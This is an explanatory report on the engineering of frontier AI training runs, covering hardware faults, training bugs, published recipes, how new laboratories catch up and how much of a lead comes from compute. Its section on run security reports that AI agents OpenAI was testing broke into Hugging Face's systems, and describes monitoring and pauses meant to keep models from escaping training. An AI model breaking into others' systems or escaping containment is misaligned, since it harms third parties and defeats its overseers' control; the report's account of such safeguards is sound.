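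Some defective chips occasionally calculate wrongly. This is called *silent data corruption*, and combining the gradients spreads it to every copy of the model. If one of 128 copies gives a value 10 million too high, the average is about 78,000 too high. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to such corruption, about one every nine days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites a similar estimate from Google of one event every week or two during Gemini training.

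On Meta's 32,000-chip job, engineers traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted or impossible numbers to seven machines, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers identified the machine that held those weights and confirmed that it was faulty.

When a faulty machine is hard to find, ByteDance divides the machines into groups and replays the training job in each group to see where the fault recurs. It then regroups the machines so that no two from the same original group are together, and replays the job. The faulty machine is the only one that was in a failing group both times. This works if only one machine is faulty and the fault recurs when the group repeats the job. Ordinary testing is less reliable. The chip maker's own diagnostic tool caught only about 70 percent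 of these defects, and in one case it caused a fault by removing a setting that had kept the chips at a fixed speed.

Engineers also introduce faults, because they keep improving the software during the run. Deliberate stops to change code or data made up 17 percent of the incidents ByteDance recorded in three months. These changes raised the chips' useful speed over the initial version by 25 percent in one large run and 58 percent in another. But when the engineers introduced training on long texts, the new code caused several failures.

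Some problems appear only at full scale, where testing is too expensive to do often. Meta partly got around this by simulating 100,000 chips on ordinary processors, which exchanged the same messages as the chips would but skipped the arithmetic. In the simulation, the software took nine seconds to agree on which groups were healthy. Engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready, and the cluster later showed the same delay. The method cannot find faults in the chips' own code.

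### The bug in GPT-4.5

OpenAI staff discussed a more elusive fault in 2025, when they spoke publicly about training GPT-4.5. The model needed more compute than any single cluster had, and the software used for GPT-4 could not have handled the training run. The team prepared with several very large trial runs.

During the real run, the job crashed occasionally, perhaps once in a hundred or a thousand steps. Lockwood quotes one speaker who called the crashes "very easy to dismiss", but the team kept looking for the cause. It was a bug in the function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, a widely used AI software library. According to TIMEWELL, the bug occurred only with certain data and paths through the code, and made the program use the wrong part of memory. OpenAI had special code for most cases and called PyTorch's functions only for unusual ones, so the bug rarely appeared.

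Automatic restarts would have hidden this bug well. At 20 seconds a step, a crash every thousand steps happens about once every five and a half hours, less often than Llama 3's ordinary interruptions, and the software could have reloaded a checkpoint each time and continued. But a program that sometimes uses the wrong memory may also produce wrong numbers without crashing. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes the result as silent errors that took extensive work to isolate. It is unclear how much they affected the model.

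Investigating every anomaly would also be expensive. A member of the team said that about half the time, a run that looked really bad turned out to be fine. Deciding which warnings justify stopping thousands of chips takes judgement, and much of that judgement is probably tacit. Manufacturers cannot always help. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that at its scale the company encountered types of failure the vendors had never seen.

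### Reinforcement learning

In pretraining, every step takes about the same time. Reinforcement learning is less regular, because the model has to produce its own attempts before it can learn from them. Some chips generate attempts while others adjust the weights, and an attempt that involves running programs or using other tools can take much longer than a short answer.

This arrangement also allows a system to restart only the part that failed. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) tested such a system on 128 chips, with a deliberate fault every ten steps. Restarts took up less than 5 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent under ByteDance's system. The test was small and the faults came at regular intervals, so the advantage in a real frontier run is uncertain.

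Scoring errors are harder to notice than a dead chip because the software runs as intended while the model learns the wrong behavior. Meta had this problem in Llama 3's post-training, which used comparisons between better and worse answers instead of full reinforcement learning. The method also scored the hidden markers that show where a message begins and ends, and the model began to repeat itself or stop abruptly. Hardware monitors would not have detected this, so someone had to examine the answers.

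Mistakes made earlier in a training run may surface only during reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI gave its model extra science, mathematics and code late in pretraining to prepare it for this stage. If such a mixture were poor, the team might not find out until months after choosing it.

### Keeping a run secure

In 2026, keeping the model from escaping its own training became a prominent new requirement. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted on 18 August, cites the break-in as a reason for slowing down, along with early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks.

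Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Tighter security took a lot of engineering and delayed research. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the compute used to run the monitored models. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

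In September OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a *safety case*, an organized argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI acknowledges in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company also said that frontier training should take place without live internet access.

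The idea resembles the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, but SUBSAFE can refer to known pressures and tested materials, whereas a model's abilities change during training. SUBSAFE also separates safety decisions from the schedule, while OpenAI's own internal bodies oversee its reviews.

### Starting again after a failure

Like the submarines and rockets, a training run can fail even when each part works on its own, and a full rehearsal costs nearly as much as the real thing. The Soviet engineers who could not test the N1's whole first stage faced a problem similar to Foreman's with the 80-billion-weight model. The consequences of failure, however, are very different.

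If an hour of one chip's time costs $2, a crash that wastes ten minutes of work on 16,384 chips costs about $5,500. A silent fault that forces the team to go back a week costs $5.5 million, and repeating the whole 54-day run costs about $42 million. A large company can survive even the largest of these losses. The loss of the submarine *Thresher* was irreversible. The Hugging Face break-in is closer to that case, because reloading a checkpoint does not undo what a model has done to someone else's computers.

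Failures that do little damage also make it easier to learn. At Llama 3's interruption rate, a new team with 16,384 chips would deal with nearly eight a day, and within two months it would have more practice with failures than a shipyard gets in decades. But faults like the one in GPT-4.5 may appear only a few times in a run, and some will not appear until the next increase in scale. A newcomer could therefore become good at restarting its machines long before it learns which strange results it can safely ignore.

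## Whether new AI laboratories can reach the frontier

A new laboratory can learn about some faults from other developers, who have published a great deal about how they train their models. It can download detailed training recipes, the software to carry them out and, in a few cases, the logs of a finished run. If it has money, it can also hire people who have worked on such runs elsewhere. Since 2023 several companies have come close to the frontier this way, some in less than two years, though others with ample money have fallen short.

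### What a published recipe contains

In December 2024, DeepSeek gave new laboratories one of the fullest public accounts of how to train a large model. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the design of a model with 671 billion weights and how the team divided the training among 2,048 Nvidia chips. The model is a *mixture of experts*. It contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so about 37 billion weights are active at a time. The team never had to return to an earlier checkpoint during training. DeepSeek estimated the training cost at $5.6 million, at $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes all the earlier research and trial runs, some of which a laboratory that reads the report can avoid repeating.

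One example is DeepSeek's method of spreading tokens evenly across experts. A mixture-of-experts model works badly if most tokens go to a few experts. The usual remedy penalizes uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias, a number that raises or lowers its chance of selection. After every step, the software lowers the bias of overused experts by a fixed amount and raises that of underused ones. A competent engineer could program this from the description alone, so the insight is transferable in the strict sense.

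Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) went further in *Olmo 3*, releasing the data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs of a model with 32 billion weights. The work took about 56 days on up to 1,024 chips, which comes to $2.75 million at the same hourly price. They also reported that one stage of post-training needed about 18 hours of computing but took several days because the cluster was unstable. Reinforcement learning took five days, at least one of which was lost to similar problems.

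If information were all that mattered, groups that work in the open should get similar results. Ettinger and colleagues tested several of these groups' models before post-training, along with Qwen 2.5, whose developer, Alibaba, kept its data private.

| Model | Weights | Mathematics | Code | Multiple choice outside science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 32 billion | 61.9 | 39.7 | 85.6 |
| Marin | 32 billion | 49.3 | 30.8 | 84.5 |
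| Apertus | 70 billion | 39.7 | 23.3 | 78.5 |
| Gaperon | 24 billion | 20.7 | 19.4 | 64.1 |
| K2-V2 | 70 billion | 72.9 | 38.4 | 84.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 64.7 | 48.3 | 89.3 |

Olmo 3 and Marin are the same size and score nearly the same on general questions, but their mathematics scores differ by more than 12 points. The groups had different budgets and aims (Apertus, a Swiss model, covers hundreds of languages), and the Olmo team chose the tests. Still, the scores vary widely for groups that could read most of the same papers, and they vary most in mathematics and code, where the choice of data matters a great deal.

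Papers also tend to leave out the mistakes. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which uses the company's small model SmolLM3 as its example, is meant to include them. After a trillion tokens the model was doing worse than the team expected, although nothing had crashed. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) explains the cause. When several chips share a layer, each fills its part with random numbers before training starts. A program generates these numbers from a starting number called a seed. A bug gave every chip the same seed, so parts that should have differed started with the same values, and the team had to restart training.

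The team had trained other models and knew roughly what to expect, so it could notice that this one was slightly disappointing. A beginner might well have continued training it. *What training a world-class LLM looks like* reports that experiments and debugging took more than 160,000 chip-hours, over half as many as the final run.

### How an 8-bit trick became shared code

One of DeepSeek's methods for training with 8-bit numbers went from a specialist's workaround to a free download in about two months. Chips can multiply 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones and store them in half the memory, but an 8-bit number holds little more than one significant digit. Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, as *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) points out, but no open large model had used it.

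Software multiplies each set of numbers by a scale factor so that they fit the format's narrow range. Earlier schemes used one factor for a whole row of numbers or more, so a single very large value could squeeze the others toward zero. DeepSeek gave every group of 128 numbers its own factor. Nvidia's chips also kept only 14 bits when they added up the results, so DeepSeek regularly moved the running totals to 32-bit storage. It kept the most sensitive parts of the model, such as the part that chooses experts, in a more precise format, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). Before using the method on the full model, the team tested it on models with 16 billion and 230 billion weights, and accuracy fell by less than 0.25 percent.

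All this needed custom code for the chips, which *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) treats as evidence that earlier 8-bit schemes had not been worth using. Few engineers have years of practice in such programming, and *Patterns of successful AI research labs* lists it first among a good laboratory's needs. In late February 2025 DeepSeek released the central piece of code, so others no longer needed to write it. They still had to check that the format suited their own model, because a format that works with one design and set of settings may fail with another.

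### Methods that misbehave in new combinations

Muon, the optimizer that became unstable in Foreman's long run, has been public since 2024, when Keller Jordan and colleagues published it in a blog post with code. Developers still cite the post, as Arcee did in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Models learn more from each token with Muon than with the standard AdamW, but Muon had a serious fault in large models.

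The fault was in *attention*, the part of a model that determines which earlier tokens matter for the next one. The model turns one token into a *query* and another into a *key*, and multiplies them to get a score. With Muon, some scores grew enormously. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), capping the scores was not enough because the products of queries and keys became too large before the cap took effect.

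The Chinese developer Moonshot AI shrank the weights instead. After each step, its software finds the highest score S in each unit of attention. If S is above a limit τ, the software multiplies the weights that produce the queries and those that produce the keys by

√(τ/S)

A score is the product of a query and a key, so it falls by the factor τ/S, back to the limit. If the limit is 100 and the score is 400, halving both sets of weights cuts the score to 100. According to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2*, the company trained a model with a trillion weights on 15.5 trillion tokens without one *loss spike*, a sudden jump in the model's error. Later in the run, the scores settled and the correction turned off automatically.

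This remedy, too, takes only a few lines of code. By July 2026 Nvidia had a guide to using Muon with its reinforcement learning software, and *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) cites that guide. But in the paper's experiments, Muon's advantage depended on its settings and narrowed when the researchers tuned AdamW more carefully. The paper concludes that engineers have to choose a complete recipe, including the learning rate and how updates are scaled, and cannot judge the optimizer alone. In October, *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) reported the further side effect named in its title.

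Software suppliers take over some of this work. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, free software for running it and training it further with reinforcement learning was ready the same day. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) explains that the model's new design broke most of the assumptions in such software, and that Moonshot and Nvidia helped adapt the software. A newcomer could therefore start from K3 at once, but it would learn much less about how to pretrain the next such model.

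### A new team's first run

*No Second Run* (2026) describes the first large training run by a newly formed team at SII and Xinxu AI. In three months, the team trained a mixture-of-experts model called 801 on 11.8 trillion tokens. The model has 30 billion weights, about 3 billion of them active. In the team's own tests, it beat an Alibaba model of the same size released about eighteen months earlier, but trailed a slightly larger and newer one.

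The team first ran two pilots, which it stopped after 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. Together they used about a third as much text as the main run. After one trillion tokens, the average score on 22 tests was 47.8 in the first pilot, 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. The team had changed the data and the recipe together, so it is unclear which change helped most.

One fault in the second pilot was a severe imbalance between experts in two of the model's layers, although the balance figure for the whole model looked normal. The symptom appeared in the training team's measurements, but the cause was an infrastructure change that interacted with the optimizer's settings, so no single team had all the evidence. Kasper's engineers had a similar problem with their aligner.

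The team found that its scarcest resource was memory of what it had already tried. It most often wasted effort by reinvestigating questions that someone had settled weeks earlier. It set up a shared record of failures and successes and searched it with AI agents, which earlier newcomers did not have. With this help, the team resolved five faults of this mixed kind in about a month.

The table sets this run beside the others, using the rule of thumb that pretraining takes six arithmetic operations per active weight and token.

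| Model | What the developer had trained before | Operations, in units of 10²⁴ | Trouble the developer reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 801 | Nothing, as a team | 0.2 | Two pilots stopped early |
| SmolLM3 | Smaller models | 0.2 | Restart after 1 trillion tokens |
| Olmo 3 | Olmo 2 | 1.1 | Crashes, and days lost in post-training |
| Kimi K2 | A smaller mixture of experts | 3.0 | No loss spikes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V2 | 3.3 | No return to an earlier checkpoint |
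| Llama 3 405B | Llama 2 | 38 | Three major manual interventions |

The bigger runs went more smoothly, as one would expect if practice matters more than reading. But this is weak evidence, because companies choose what to report and Hugging Face wrote its guide to publicize its mistakes. It is clearer that the new team succeeded at less than a hundredth of the scale of Llama 3, a model from 2024.

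### Why yesterday's frontier gets easier

After OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, Hugging Face organized a project to build an open equivalent. Dozens of people worked for a year on the software and data for a model with 175 billion weights. Five years later, Hugging Face estimated that two or three people with enough compute could pretrain a model like Llama 3.

New laboratories would rely heavily on other people's work. Megatron-LM, the training software that Moonshot used for Kimi K2, has 93,000 lines of core code, and Hugging Face warns that beginners find it hard to modify. Alibaba also based the design of its first Qwen models on Llama, and Moonshot started from the design of DeepSeek-V3. A laboratory that starts with a proven design benefits from thousands of experiments, including many whose results nobody wrote down.

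Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, gives a similar estimate for post-training in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. Tülu 3, an earlier project of his, had more than 20 authors, ran for four or five months on 100 to 600 chips, and tested about a thousand checkpoints. He thinks that two to four engineers could now apply its methods, and that advancing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work.

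OpenAI's work on GPT-4.5 suggests why the newest models remain hard to build, even for the company that built GPT-4. Lockwood quotes OpenAI's system architect as saying that the training run was "at the edge of what we could keep up with". Early on, it performed so far below prediction that it was expected to finish about two years later, until the team fixed several faults during the run. A rival that knew everything about GPT-4 would have faced the same faults with less experience of similar ones.

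New methods also reduce the compute needed to match earlier results. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that the reasoning techniques of 2024 cut the pretraining needed for a given performance about tenfold. Followers benefit as much as leaders do, but leaders can use the compute they save to train a better model.

### Hiring people who have done it before

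Former OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021 and built the infrastructure for training large models in less than a year. By 2022, EleutherAI, a volunteer group with very little money, had trained a model with 20 billion weights. Google's largest model at the time was more than 25 times as large.

In 2022, observers disagreed about what such cases meant. Some took Anthropic's quick start as evidence that a few experienced people could rebuild what a leading laboratory had, and EleutherAI's success as evidence that even experience was not essential. Others expected established laboratories to pull further ahead as the work became more complicated. Anthropic has since done far better than the pessimists would have guessed, and in September 2026 its Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index, which combines scores from many tests. EleutherAI never trained a frontier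 model. Talented amateurs could learn the method, but they could not pay for training at frontier scale and so did not get the practice that comes with it.

Experienced people can also fail to work well together. Lambert writes in Interconnects that the groups that build the core model in successful laboratories stay small while the company around them grows. A laboratory makes only a few big pretraining runs a year, and a handful of people have to decide which improvements go into each. Lambert thinks adding people to that job does not help, although data collection and testing teams can grow easily. If managers insist that their own group's work go into the model, or impose a technical choice that the experiments do not support, the company may do plenty of good research and still be unable to combine it into a model.

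Like most descriptions of integration capability, Lambert's is hard to test. He relied partly on private conversations that nobody else can check, and he identified Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google as well run after they had released strong models. His remark about Meta is more useful because he made it in early 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4. He wrote that Meta had wonderful talent and resources but still seemed to be looking for the right culture.

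Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many of the developers who tried it. Hugging Face's guide to the main families of open models puts a gravestone next to Llama's name. Meta had achieved over 90 percent effective training time on Llama 3, so it almost certainly knew how to keep a large cluster running, but that skill is evidently not enough to make a good model.

Meta responded by buying experience. In June 2025 it paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere, offering some of them very high pay. *Patterns of successful AI research labs* recommends the opposite approach of starting with three to seven people who work well together and adding others slowly. Meta released the new laboratory's first model,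 Muse Spark, in April 2026, about ten months after the deal. So a team assembled quickly can produce a flagship model within a year, at least in a company that already has the chips, the software and several thousand engineers.

### How long the newcomers took

| Company | Starting point | First strong model afterwards | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Founded April 2023 | Mistral Large, February 2024 | 10 months |
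| DeepSeek | Founded mid-2023 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | About 17 months |
| xAI | Founded March 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 23 months |
| Meta | Llama 4, April 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 12 months |
| Xiaomi | First MiMo model, April 2025 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, September 2026 | 17 months |

These times are shorter than the eighteen years the Soviet Union took to quiet its submarines and the ten years before a second company landed an orbital booster. They also understate the newcomers' preparation, because all five had experienced people when they tried to reach the frontier. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that already had engineers and thousands of chips. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and two of them had worked on the first Llama at Meta. Xiaomi had trained smaller language models before MiMo, and it hired Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's models.

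A strong model does not secure a lab a lasting place at the frontier. In 2024, Mistral claimed that its model was second only to GPT-4 among those generally available through an API. Hugging Face's list of good open models to build on, updated in early 2026, includes one from Xiaomi and none from Mistral, though Hugging Face does not claim the list is complete.

xAI's record suggests that hardware alone does not keep a company at the top. According to Epoch AI, xAI had the largest operating AI data centre in the world in September 2026, but its Grok 4.7 scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, reported 46.3 for its own latest model. A new data centre takes months to affect a finished model, and xAI does not have to use all of its chips for training, so the score may be a poor guide to what the company can do with them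 next year.

### When the chips change

Most of this shared know-how depends on using Nvidia's chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei engineers in its offices. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. The account came from unnamed sources, and Chinese chips and software have had more than a year to improve since then.

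If the report is right, DeepSeek had trouble repeating its success on unfamiliar hardware. Its 8-bit method illustrates why. Parts of it work around a peculiarity in how one generation of Nvidia chips adds numbers, and they may be useless on another chip, which will have peculiarities of its own. Lockheed carried over about 70 percent of its experience when it built a shorter version of the same airliner. Nobody has published a comparable figure for a change of chips, but it could well be lower for a team that has spent years tuning its code to Nvidia's.

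### The laboratories that disappeared

The table includes only companies that produced something. Inflection AI, founded in 2022, raised $1.3 billion in a single round in 2023 and planned one of the largest computing clusters of its time. In March 2024, two of its founders and most of its staff left for Microsoft. Many other failures are even less visible, because a company that abandons a disappointing training run has no reason to announce it.

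One successful rival is enough to end a lead, so the successes of new laboratories show that no leader can keep a strong model out of every competitor's reach for long. But a government that wants to know whether its own national laboratory would succeed also needs to count the failures, and nobody has a full list of them.

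## How much of an AI lead is compute and how much is skill

The laboratories that reached the frontier had both plenty of chips and experienced staff, so their histories cannot show which mattered more. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tries to separate the two statistically, using the training compute and test scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It concludes that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, which seems to leave little room for integration capability or secret methods.

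### A regression on 809 models

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. The regression is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score, corrected for lucky guesses. The left side is the *log-odds* of the score, which is zero at 50 percent and has no upper limit. It suits test scores because a model that already gets 90 percent cannot gain another 20 points. C is the training compute, counted as six operations per weight for each token. β₀ is a constant, and β is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate β at 0.79, enough to raise a score from 50 to 69 percent.

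The term δ depends on which of three periods a model came out in, and captures improvements that reached the whole field. The term ν is *developer-specific efficiency*, the extra performance a developer gets from the same compute as others. Ten large developers each have their own ν, and the others share one with developers of similar size. The term ε is the remainder, which could reflect a model's specialization in code or an experiment that went well.

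Dividing an effect by β (0.79) gives the equivalent change in log₁₀ compute. Between the first and last periods, δ rose by 0.69, so the field's shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

The best model's score rose from 30.2 percent in the first period, for Meta's Llama 2 70B, to 84.6 percent in the last, for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The regression divides this improvement as follows.

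| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared by the whole field | +0.7 |
| OpenAI's efficiency compared with Meta's | +0.3 |
| Everything else about the two models | −1.3 |
| Total (the parts are rounded) | +2.5 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement, because GPT-4.5 did worse than the regression predicts for a model of its size.

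### What the 80 to 90 percent refers to

The headline figure comes from a separate calculation that divides up each top model's own score. It attributes 77 percent of Llama 2 70B's score and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's to compute. The published coefficients reproduce both numbers if the baseline is a model trained with about 10¹⁸ operations, roughly one four-billionth of GPT-4.5's compute. The 88 percent therefore mainly reflects GPT-4.5's advantage over a tiny model. It is a poor guide to leads, because rivals at the same date may differ in compute by a factor of ten or hardly at all. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 percent of the variation in scores, developers 14 percent and release period about 7 percent, leaving 47 percent unexplained.

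The compute figures are also uncertain. OpenAI has not published how much compute GPT-4.5 used, so the study relies on an outside estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ operations. That is eight times what Epoch AI guesses for xAI's later Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 used only as much as Grok 4, compute would still account for about 2.2 of the 2.5 points, so an error of that size alone would not overturn the conclusion.

A second, more serious problem is the study's training compute figure for DeepSeek-V3. The figure, about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, matches a calculation that counts all 671 billion weights, but only 37 billion are active for each token, so the true figure is about one-eighteenth as large. Mertens and colleagues use this model to check their result without the outside estimates. They attribute 1.5 of the 1.8 rise in log-odds from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3 to compute. With the smaller figure and the same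 coefficients, compute would account for about 0.5, or roughly a quarter of the rise.

The value of β also depends on which models go into the regression. When it includes only the 61 largest models from major developers, β is 0.47, compute accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's estimated efficiency advantage over Meta rises from about 2 times to about 30 times. The data leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues report that adding the ten available reasoning models makes progress at the frontier less dependent on compute. Compute was probably still the largest single cause of progress in those years, but the evidence does not support a figure as precise as 80 to 90 percent.

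### Skill inside the compute figure

Even accurate compute figures would include some skill, because C counts only the operations that went into the finished model. Meta's projected rise in effective training time from 44 to 80 percent, for example, would count as 1.8 times the compute, although it would come from better engineering on the same chips. Failed runs do not appear in the data, so a developer that could afford ten times the compute but could not complete the run would appear only through its smaller models and would seem to lack the chips for a larger one.

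The regression also gives each developer a single ν for the whole period. If a company gets better at training while its runs grow larger, both changes will raise its later models' scores, but the regression will tend to attribute much of the gain to compute. Mertens and colleagues say they had too few models per company to let ν change over time. And a company with good models can raise money for chips more easily, so its compute is partly a result of earlier skill.

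Comparing similar models from the same months avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and estimates the training compute of some models.

| Model | Released | Estimated compute, in units of 10²⁴ operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
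| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

These scores have overlapping margins of error, yet the compute behind them differs by a factor of more than 100. The two Chinese developers had a few extra months to learn from others. OpenAI had no such advantage over xAI and still scored slightly higher with about an eighth of the compute, though Epoch AI labels both compute figures speculative. xAI was founded in 2023, so a newcomer with enough money can evidently learn to complete an enormous run within about two years. Getting the most out of the compute seems to be a separate skill that takes longer to learn or is easier to get wrong.

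### Efficiency varies within companies too

Mertens and colleagues found that the most efficient large developers, Nvidia and Microsoft, were up to 61 times as efficient as the group of small developers. Among the ten large developers, the most efficient was about 27 times as efficient as the least efficient, and that gap would shrink if the study counted DeepSeek's compute correctly.

The estimates for frontier companies are very imprecise. OpenAI is estimated to be about ten times as efficient as small developers, but the 95 percent range runs from a fifth as efficient to more than 500 times as efficient. The data are consistent with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each having no special efficiency or an enormous advantage.

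Some of the measured efficiency comes from compute used to train other models. One of the most efficient models in the data is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and retraining the smaller version on the larger model's outputs. The study counts only the compute used for retraining, so the original model's compute appears as Nvidia's skill. Training on a competitor's outputs raises a developer's measured efficiency in the same way.

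Efficiency also varies widely among models from the same company. After allowing for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. For models with the same compute, that is roughly the difference between scoring 65 and 35 percent. On a mathematics test the ratio was 186. If each company had a dependable method, its models should be much closer in efficiency. Some of the spread must come from models built for special purposes and from errors in the compute figures, and a company may well have learned from its weaker models. Still, these data show little sign of the steady, repeatable performance that integration capability implies.

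### Making up for a tenfold gap in compute

If followers could make up for scarce chips with skill, compute would protect a lead much less. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how likely this is. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) combined. Followers like these can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the leaders' outputs. None of these narrows the gap unless it helps followers more than leaders, because a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap as large as before.

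Scarce compute does encourage labs to use it efficiently, and a leader may avoid risky ideas because a failed run costs it more. But testing new ideas takes compute, and some methods bring larger gains in larger runs. Leaders can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

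Copying can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein structure predictor, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But a follower has to work out which methods matter and then spend perhaps three months on a new training run, while the leader keeps improving. The leader can also copy the follower, especially if the follower publishes its models. Epoch AI thinks distillation helps followers most, but probably not enough to offset a tenfold gap by itself.

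A rough calculation suggests that followers catch up faster than their compute alone would allow. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as it did from 2012 to 2023, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about 27 months to match the leader's current performance. If the follower's compute also quadruples each year, the wait falls to about 11 months. Most measured lags are between three and eight months. Distillation may explain some of the difference, as may tests that overstate followers' performance. The gap in compute for individual training runs can also be smaller than the gap in total budgets.

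### What followers spend on experiments

A leader has to run many experiments to find out what works. If its insights transferred freely, a follower could skip most of them and spend its money on final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) tests this using the accounts that MiniMax and Z.ai published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

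| Company and period | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs | Other spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

The other spending covers experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. MiniMax fits the prediction fairly well, but Z.ai looks much like OpenAI. Even MiniMax's share depends partly on a rough estimate for its video model. Excluding that model lowers the share to about 12 percent, but this figure is too low because MiniMax's total still includes video research. Denain and Wu call the result inconclusive.

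In absolute terms, followers appear to save far more. Excluding final runs, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion, MiniMax $109 million and Z.ai $189 million. The two followers therefore spent between 2 and 4 percent as much as OpenAI, yet produced models only months behind the frontier. Smaller models need smaller experiments, which explains some of the saving. The rest is what one would expect if followers learned a great deal from leaders without paying for it.

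It is less clear why they still spend most of their research compute on experiments. They may be developing new ideas, or testing whether borrowed methods work with their own data and chips, as developers had to do with the Muon optimizer. The accounts do not separate these two uses. Testing borrowed methods would be part of what they spend on absorptive capacity, the ability to use outside knowledge, and no published paper could remove the need for it.

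### How many months behind

Most published estimates of the lag between AI models compare *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. Because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, these comparisons also give a rough idea of how far China trails the United States.

Besides Epoch AI, two government bodies have produced estimates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) based one on outside data, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and another on its own tests, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) based its estimate on tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Mozilla published an estimate in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Epoch AI's newest results are in *Open-weight models*, and the most recent estimate is in Raschka's *How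 Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

| Source and date | What it measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| AISI, December 2025 | Outside data | 4 to 8 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
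| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
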